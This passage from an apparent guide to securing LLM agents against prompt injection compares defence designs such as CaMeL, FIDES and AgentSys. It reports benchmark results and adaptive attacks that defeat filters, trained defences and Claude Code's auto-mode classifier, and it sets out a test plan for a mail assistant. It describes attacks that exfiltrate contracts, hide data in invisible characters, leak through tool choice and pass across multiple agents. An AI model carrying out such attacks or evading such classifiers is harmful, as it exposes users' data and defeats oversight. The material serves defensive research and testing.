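Ordinary code can also set recipients and destinations. When the user answers a message, the code takes the recipient from the sender's address in the mail service's record, so nothing in the body can redirect the reply. For a new message, the user picks the recipient from the address book. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a rule allowing only recipients inside the company keeps data from leaving, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert.

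Even with all four changes, an attacker can influence the content of a reply sent to the right person. Limiting that influence requires controlling what each model reads and what its output can be used to decide.

### Six patterns and the tasks they rule out

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees, and each one leaves the agent unable to do some tasks.

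| Pattern | What the model reads | What it can decide | What the system can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The user's request, but no results | Which of a fixed list of actions to run | React to what an action returns, or handle a request nobody planned for |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then tool results once the plan is fixed | The list of actions, before reading any results | Choose a new step because of something it found |
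| Map-reduce | One outside item per model call | A restricted answer about that item, such as yes or no | Relate details in different items that the restricted answers leave out |
| Dual LLM | A planning model reads the request; a second model reads outside text | The planner chooses the tools; the second model only supplies values | Follow directions contained in the outside text |
| Code-then-execute | The same as in Dual LLM | The planner writes a complete program in advance | Carry out tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand |
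| Context-minimisation | The request at first, then only the results | A query, then the wording of the answer | Tailor the answer to details that the query left out |

Plan-then-execute prevents outside text from changing which actions an agent takes, but the text can still change what those actions contain. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the manager. A planted calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change what goes in the email. General-purpose tools make this worse. An agent that has committed to using only "find" and "move" commands could still find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

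The map-reduce pattern also limits what a model can output after reading outside text. For example, to collect this month's invoices, software gives each file to a separate model call that can answer only yes or no. Planted text in a file can cause it to be counted as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by sending a fake invoice. The protection depends on the restricted answer. If each call returned a free-text summary and another model combined the summaries, planted text could reach that second model.

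Context-minimisation mainly addresses direct injection. For example, a customer asking a car dealer's chatbot for a quote may add text meant to get a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and software removes the customer's words before the model writes the answer. This does not protect against text planted in the database results.

### CaMeL, from the request to the tool call

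Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the fourth pattern for an assistant that works with a person's email. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes a gap in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles such a request in four steps:

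1. **Planning.** A model that receives only the user's request writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, opens the document and sends it.
2. **Reading.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address. Software stores them as variables, and the planning model never receives their contents.
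3. **Labelling.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries the notes' label.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

The Dual LLM pattern has only the first two steps. Someone who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and even a correct plan would then send the document to the wrong person. In CaMeL, a policy can require the recipient to be an address the user already trusts. If it isn't, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user.

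CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long plan can fail at its last step after earlier steps have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the entire program before any tool runs. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the system disconnects a computer from the network. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, must still be checked while the program runs.

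### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often use AgentDojo to measure how much these designs reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. This 2024 benchmark simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. An agent attempts 97 ordinary tasks, and software checks whether it did what the user wanted. The security test plants an attacker's goal in data the agent will read during a task, and software checks whether the agent carried it out. The usual set has 629 such cases.

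In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 30.66 percent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.54 to 29.97 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result, with 29 of 97 tasks completed and no successful attacks. Both teams were presenting rival systems, and the SecureClaw team ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. These reruns support the CaMeL paper's claim that its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo only for the benchmark's attacks, because most ordinary tasks were not completed.

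A much simpler measure is to have the model pick the tools it needs before it reads any data, and then disable the rest. In tests by Wen and colleagues, this cut the attack success rate to 8.34 percent and lowered task completion by only two percentage points. It is worth doing, but it doesn't help when the attack relies on a tool that the user's task also requires.

How much CaMeL reduces performance probably depends on the model that writes the programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version with five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. However, AgentDojo's tasks are short. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) counted an average of 4.9 tool calls in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, compared with 41.1 in its own version's plans for operating a computer's desktop.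 A desktop program has to include steps for many more situations before it starts running.

Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself and worries about asking ordinary users to do it.

### How labels spread and why they accumulate

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. A label can record the set R of people who may read the data and its level of trust t. When a system combines two pieces of data, *APPA* (2026) calculates the new label like this:

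(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

When a system combines two inputs, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is no more trustworthy than the less trustworthy input. For example, the mail assistant might summarise a client's email together with a draft contract. If the user and the client are allowed to read the email, and the user and a solicitor are allowed to read the draft, only the user may read the summary. The summary is also untrusted because an outsider wrote the email.

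In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, the tool-less model's output inherits the labels of everything the model read, even if the model rewords the data. An attacker's address therefore stays untrusted after the model copies it from an email.

In an ordinary agent, every output inherits the combined label of the whole context. Combining labels keeps only the readers that all of them allow and the lowest trust level among them, so the label can get stricter as a session goes on but never looser. After a few emails from different people, the assistant can write only to the user and can't run any tool that requires trusted input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the context's label "can quickly become too restrictive".

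*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system Microsoft built to slow this accumulation. If a tool result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it.

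Sometimes the planner needs information from the data to choose the next step. For example, a user might ask the assistant to create a calendar event if any of three new emails requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can let the planner read that answer because a single bit is unlikely to carry a planted command. The isolated model then extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading its contents. A stranger can still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but can't turn the request into an email to someone else.

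The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The ordinary agent with label checks keeps all its data in one context.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

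Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50. FIDES did worse on travel because the policies already allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted data, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. With o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's average lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent.

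The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and, by the researchers' count, never against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so their result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. Developers of a real product don't know which fields an attacker will choose, so they have to list who can write to each field and base the labels on that.

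Some tasks need exceptions to the labels, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds. Declassification permits a particular release of sensitive information, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. For example, if the user picks a delivery address from an email and confirms it for one order, software can endorse the address for that order only. A broader exception would let the software send a contract to the same address the following week.

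### Isolate the working context

Text that an ordinary agent reads early stays in its context for every later decision. In tasks with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.53 percent of the time when they first appeared in the first call's result, compared with 15.38 percent for the second and 5.88 percent for the third. Later attacks may succeed less often partly because the agent has fewer steps left to carry them out.

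AgentSys keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the result and fills in those fields, without access to the user's request or the main conversation. The main agent receives the completed fields, and the system discards the worker's context.

A worker may need more tools to finish its job. If it tries to call one that could change something, a separate model, which does not see the raw data, compares the call with the user's request and the earlier calls. If that model rejects the call, another model removes instruction-like text from the tool result, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

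With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys completed 64.36 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and 0.78 percent of attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, 4.25 percent of attacks succeeded. Isolation provided much of the protection. Without the two checking models, 2.19 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, although task completion dropped to 56.10 percent. With the checking models but no isolation, 8.62 percent succeeded. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

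When another model repeatedly revised the attacks against AgentSys, the success rate rose to an average of 2.06 percent across the four settings. The rate in banking was 6.94 percent. An attack is most likely to get through in a text field. A worker asked for a name can return a name followed by a planted command, and the main agent then reads both. The software doesn't strictly enforce the requested fields, because it accepts any reply that parses as a JSON object, a standard format for structured data. The checking model also doesn't review tool calls that the main agent makes itself.

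AgentSys therefore makes attacks less likely but does not rule them out. A mail assistant that used it would still need ordinary code to set the recipients. A stricter version could also reject unexpected fields and replace free text with numbers, dates or choices from a list wherever the task allows.

### What the guarantees leave open

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan made from the user's request. Its policies can also guarantee that a file goes only to people allowed to read it, but an attacker can still do damage without violating either guarantee.

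False content is the simplest case. In a FIDES example, the user asks the system to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails can make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the system then sends to the colleague as planned. An attacker could also make the model falsely report that a client has accepted a price. Requiring the content to be trusted would block these attacks, but it would also block every summary of outside email.

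An attacker can also supply wrong data to a permitted action. If a plan pays a saved supplier the amount on an invoice, a policy that checks only the supplier will allow a payment ten times too large. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hostile message that leads an assistant to hide sensitive data in its reply using characters that don't appear on screen. The user may have approved both the reply and the recipient. Software can remove such characters, but it can't recognise every way of hiding information in ordinary words.

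A badly written policy can permit harmful actions. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but the researchers discounted all three after inspecting them. Across their tests, they discounted attacks that the policies had blocked but the benchmark had miscounted, attacks that only altered text, and actions that the policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message that contained no web address and revealed nothing confidential. "No successful attacks" in such a test therefore means that nothing broke the policies, though a fraudulent Slack message that they allowed could still deceive a colleague.

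The guarantees also depend on certain inputs being trustworthy. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists among the system's gaps. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planner receives text that the design was supposed to keep from it. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a malicious description could manipulate its planner too.

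Labels can miss information that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. Paul's attack on Claude worked this way, spelling out a user's name through the links Claude opened. FIDES tracks the data in a tool call, but not what an observer can learn from which call the agent made. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that such leaks can be made efficient. SPA addresses this by giving every step in a program branch the label of the data that decided which branch to take. This stricter rule will also block more ordinary work.

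Protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained planted text, and a coordinating agent put the summary into a written request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner read the planted text and added an email that sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

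On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The rate fell to zero when the agents sent instructions and outside data through separate channels. Even 0.2 percent is a problem for a design whose main advantage is a guarantee. If one mail agent reads messages and another sends them, the sender must likewise receive the text as labelled data and never as part of its instructions.

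### The mail assistant, redesigned

The main rule in the new version of the mail assistant is that no model that reads outside text can call a tool. A model that receives only what the user typed selects one of four actions: summarise new mail, find a message, draft a reply or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model that selected it never receives the results.

To produce the summary, software sends each email to a model in a separate call. The model returns a category from a fixed list and up to two sentences of plain text. Software shows this output beside the sender's recorded address, with a button that opens the original email. No model reads this output.

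To draft a reply, the user opens an email and types what they want to say. The drafting model receives that instruction, the user's notes on writing style, the email, and any earlier messages in the conversation that the sender also sent or received, so it cannot leak a contract or bank statement from elsewhere in the mailbox. Software removes invisible characters from the draft and places it in the user's mail program, where the user decides whether to send it.

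The code addresses the draft to the sender's recorded address and ignores the reply-to field. Otherwise, an attacker could forge a client's address as the sender, put their own in the reply-to field, and receive a draft based on the client's earlier messages.

Web searches run in a separate session with no access to mail or notes. Software calls the search service directly, so no model reads the search company's tool description. The software sends the company only the words the user typed, opens the first five results and follows no links inside them. A model without tools then writes a plain-text answer. Only the user can write notes, on a settings page, and no note can determine a recipient.

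Suppose an email arrives overnight that looks like a routine message from a supplier. Its hidden text is meant to make the assistant find the latest signed contract, send it to an outside address and remember that address for future contracts.

| Stage | As first proposed | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email | It enters a context with the user's notes and other mail | A single model call reads only this email |
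| The planted text asks for the contract | The model searches the mailbox and opens it | The model has no tools and no other mail |
| It supplies an outside address | The assistant sends the contract there | No model can send mail |
| It asks the assistant to remember the address | A note carries the address into later sessions | The assistant can't write notes |
| The user reads the summary | It may leave all this out, and an image can send more data to the attacker | Plain text appears beside the sender's address, but it may be false |
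| The user asks for a reply | The model can draw on the whole mailbox | The draft uses only messages the sender already has, but its wording may favour the attacker |

In the old version, the attacker had the contract before the user woke up, whereas in the new one, the email can only cause a false summary of itself unless the user makes a further decision. The user might still pay an invoice because of that summary, so the software could show the original text of emails about payments instead, as long as it selects them by a fixed rule and not by the category the model assigned.

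The user gives up a good deal in return. The redesigned assistant cannot:

- answer mail while the user is away
- draft a reply using facts or files from other conversations
- write one summary that connects several messages about the same project
- learn preferences from the user's correspondence
- compare a web page with an email in a single request
- show clickable links or images in its answers
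- address replies correctly for senders who rely on a separate reply-to address.

It also makes one model call per email and repeats the same instructions each time, which may cost more than summarizing the whole inbox in one call.

A CaMeL-style planner could restore some of these functions. For example, if the user often asks the assistant to send a named file to a saved contact, the developer could add that one task. The user's request would supply the file's name and the contact, and a policy would check that the contact may read the file. An assistant that could handle any request of this kind would need policies for every tool and every type of data in the mailbox, and someone would have to revise them whenever the tools or data types changed.

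## Measure how much still gets through

In the redesigned mail assistant, an email can still distort its own summary or slant a draft reply. Many products give their agents more freedom than this design allows because users want an agent that acts without waiting. Where no fixed limit rules out a harm, designers use defences that make a successful attack less likely, and they then have to measure how often attacks still succeed.

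### Defences that lower the odds

The easiest defence is to mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Software may put delimiters around each email, or repeat the user's request after it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One attack imitated the markers that separate speakers in a conversation. It succeeded in 46.2 percent of cases with no defence and in 45.7 percent with delimiters. Repeating the user's request cut the rate to 17.4 percent. The poor result for delimiters fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that wording affects a model more than role labels do.

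Developers can also train a model to ignore planted commands. They run attacks against it, collect the ones that work, and adjust the model until it finishes the user's task without obeying them. A larger collection of attacks doesn't always produce a safer model. Two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, collected 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B. He et al. trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. At worst, the PISmith copy fell for the attack in 19 of 40 cases, and the RL-Hammer copy in 11. The PISmith copy also did worse in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers suspect that both tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished.

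A detection filter that finds a planted command usually withholds the whole item, including the facts the user needs, as with the electricity bill in Zhang and Lu's example. In tests by He and colleagues, the filter PromptGuard held the success rate of the attack with imitation markers to 0.24 percent. But the agent completed only 16.2 percent of users' tasks, about half as many as under the same attack with no filter.

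Other defences review each action before the agent takes it. A second model may compare the action with the user's request. A system called MELON instead runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. Across five attacks on Qwen3-4B, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3 to 3.9 percent. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9 to 54.6 percent, and each task took at least twice as long.

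Finally, the software can ask a person to approve the action. This can stop an attack that has fooled every model involved, if the person reads the request and recognises the danger.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, which are texts that testers write in advance and never revise. A real attacker can try something, see what happens and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. Some were meant to stop jailbreaking and the others prompt injection. The automated attacks repeatedly generated a batch of texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

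Reported attack success rates were originally near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Marking text and repeating the user's request had each limited AgentDojo's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1 percent, but an automated search beat each defence in over 95 percent of cases. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted commands, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three filters let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. MELON failed 76 percent of the time against a search designed without knowledge of it, and 95 percent once the attacker knew how it worked.

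These results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety against someone who keeps trying. Testing a defence with an automated search may not be enough either. On a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human contestants between them succeeded in all. The results date from October 2025, and newer models may resist better. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark its own developers had used.

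Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and they block unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were unsophisticated.

### Training on more varied attacks

He and colleagues designed PIPETTE to make training attacks more varied. It sorts successful attacks into a collection by technique and rewards its attack tool for finding techniques that aren't there yet. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether outside text contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request.

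The table gives attack success rates in percent. The fixed attacks used 420 AgentDojo cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The two adaptive attacks, TAP and Genetic, used 40 cases and could try about 250 texts on each.

| Model and training | Fixed attacks, average | TAP, 40 hard cases | Genetic, 40 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 13.48 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
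| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 0.81 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.43 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 17.71 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.52 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.48 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, its maker's training only | 47.29 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.24 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The Genetic attack broke 12 of the 40 hard cases with SecOPD, another training method, but only two with PIPETTE. A team that ran only fixed attacks would have found almost no difference between the two methods. PIPETTE also kept the success rate of fixed attacks below 0.5 percent on Qwen3-4B, so GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of the four models above that level.

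The highest adaptive rate, 10 percent, means four of the 40 cases failed. He and colleagues chose those cases because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them with an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rate across all tasks may be lower. But a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger budget might break more cases.

An adaptive test can therefore be weak too. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96 percent of the time in one study and 12.5 percent in the other. The setups differed, and part of the gap may be because Llama-3.1-8B isn't very capable. It completed only 40 percent of its ordinary tasks with no added defence, and an agent that often fails at the user's task will often fail at the attacker's too. A low attack success rate on a weak model may rise when the developer upgrades to a better one.

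Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking a vendor that claims to have tested against thousands of attacks how many different techniques those attacks used, what the results were against someone who could try hundreds of times, and what share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete after its extra training.

### Human approval and Claude Code's auto mode

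In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approval requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automatic check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted commands and adds a warning to the context when it finds one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

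Anthropic argues for the change partly on the grounds that people approve requests without reading them. Users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it asks them to approve. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the permission requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic also paid for a controlled study, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

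The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. And the study measured whether people notice a plainly dangerous command, while an attacker would try to make the command look routine.

The published counts also show that adding human approval to the classifier would have blocked few additional commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a designer can't assume that a second check will catch much of what the first one misses.

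Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test models against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks aimed at leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing passwords. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer switched on, and 19.03 percent succeeded when the model had full access. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

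Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode adds, because even without it, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average.

A pilot by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gives a better idea of the classifier's own error rate. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate for ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses. It also says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk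 and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve actions all day. But he notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He argues that "99% is a failing grade" in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious package whose instructions present a second malicious package as a normal part of running its tests. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

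The attack on Claude Code mentioned earlier, which Johann Rehberger published on 26 August, worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. Claude downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

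Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which concerned planted instructions. But the victim's computer would still be running an attacker's program, so a test that counts only obeyed instructions can miss serious harm.

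*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that tested models from several developers. The security company Gray Swan and its partners, including AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States, had 464 people attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are older than the ones Trajectory Labs tested, so the contest neither confirms nor contradicts Trajectory Labs' result of zero.

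Gray Swan has repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public challenge that pays people to find indirect prompt injections in agents set up the way companies deploy them. This challenge is more relevant to a buyer because a deployed agent includes the tools, filters and permissions around the model.

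### What zero successes can prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

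The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 720 attempts, the bound is 3/720, or 0.42 percent.

But ten runs of one scenario probably aren't independent, since a model that resists a text once is likely to resist it again. If all ten runs always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the bound would rise to about 4 percent. For cases in between, statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts from ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

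n_eff = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the bound is 2.3 percent. A test with no successes cannot be used to estimate ρ, so a cautious reader should use the bound for 72 scenarios. Adding new scenarios therefore lowers the bound more than repeating old ones.

Even a very low success rate can lead to a successful attack if there are enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that chance is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts. At 0.42 percent, the more favourable bound for the Trajectory Labs test, it is over 98 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

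These calculations treat the test scenarios as a random sample of the attacks a product will face. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who finds a text that works can send it to every user. The bound also doesn't cover techniques the testers never tried.

Published rates can also use different units. The Gray Swan contest counted individual attempts, but He and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of about 250 attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.04 percent per attempt would break about 10 percent of cases. An agent with a 10 percent rate per case could therefore be harder to attack than one with a 0.5 percent rate per attempt.

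A few successful attacks are enough to show that a defence fails. Three successes in five runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 95 percent for that attack's success rate. This is far too wide to compare products, but it rules out a rate near zero.

### A test for the mail assistant

The test starts with a mailbox of invented messages, including contracts, invoices, newsletters and bank notices. Each private document contains a unique reference number. The assistant connects to a mail server and a web server that deliver nothing but record every request, so software can search the records for those numbers. A tester should also read a sample of the outgoing text, because the search may miss stolen data that an attacker has encoded or paraphrased.

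Next, the team collects about 200 realistic requests from pilot users and defines the correct result for each. Some of the emails should contain legitimate instructions, such as a courier asking the recipient to confirm a delivery time, because filters can mistake these for attacks. The team runs every request without an attack, once with the defences on and once with them off. The difference in the number of correct results shows how much legitimate work the defences block.

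Each attack scenario combines a user's request, an entry point and a harm. For the redesigned assistant, the harms should include a summary that gives the wrong bank account for an invoice and a draft that accepts terms the user never agreed to. Some scenarios should use false data that contains no command. Others should attempt actions the design is supposed to prevent, such as saving a note or sending a file, to check for implementation mistakes.

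The attackers need a full description of the defences and must be able to see the assistant's output and the filter's decisions. An automated attacker, running on the strongest model the team can get, should have at least 250 attempts at each scenario. People should then try the scenarios it failed to break. The team sorts the successful attacks by technique and withholds some from the developers. After the developers fix the problems, the team runs the withheld attacks to check whether the fixes also work on attacks the developers haven't seen.

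The team records these results separately:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Instruction followed | Planted text changed a model's output, even if no harm resulted |
| Harm completed | A private reference number reached the recording server, or a false account number appeared in the summary |
| Task completed under attack | The user got the correct result and the attacker got nothing |
| Legitimate work blocked | An ordinary request failed only when the defences were on |
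| Bad draft approved | A user sent a draft containing a planted error |

The second measure matters most, but the first can give an early warning. If planted text often changes a model's output and only a filter prevents the harm, a single filter failure is enough for an attack to succeed. The third measure needs both conditions because, as He and colleagues point out, an agent can finish the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

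Ordinary software can score most of these results by comparing records with expected values. When a model has to judge a summary or a draft, a person should check every attack reported as successful and a sample of those reported as failed. Nasr and colleagues warn that text written to fool one model can also fool the model that grades it, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

The last measure requires real users, because the redesigned assistant relies on the user to read each draft before sending it. Volunteers agree in advance to hidden tests and use the assistant for several days. Occasionally, the software changes a draft, for example by replacing the user's bank details, and intercepts the message if the volunteer sends it. The team should compare drafts from early and late in the day, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as their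 sessions went on.

Suppose the automated and human attackers work through 150 different scenarios and cause no harm in any of them. The upper bound is 3/150, so attackers with the same skill and budget could still succeed in up to 2 percent of similar scenarios. Suppose also that 12 of the 200 ordinary requests, or 6 percent, fail only when the defences are on. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 to 10 percent. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would lose about one a day to the defences. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on the harm involved and what the feature is worth to its users.

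The results apply only to the version the team tested. A new model, filter, tool or system prompt can change them, and a supplier may update a model without changing its name. Fixed attacks take little effort to repeat, so the team can run them every night to detect such changes. A sudden rise in their success rate shows that something has changed, but the team still needs another round of adaptive attacks before each major release, even if the rate stays low.

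## Decide whether to keep, restrict or remove the feature

The mail assistant carries some risk even after a test with no successful attacks, so somebody has to decide whether the feature is worth that risk. As a starting point, David C writes that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". He also wants the people who own the risk, not only the developers, to know that no product they buy will remove it.

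### When a feature cannot be defended

David C doesn't say how a team can tell that a risk is intolerable. A workable rule is that a feature cannot be defended if all of these conditions hold:

- An attacker can make it complete a serious effect, such as sending a contract to a stranger.
- No independent control limits that effect.
- Adding such a control would remove the feature's purpose.

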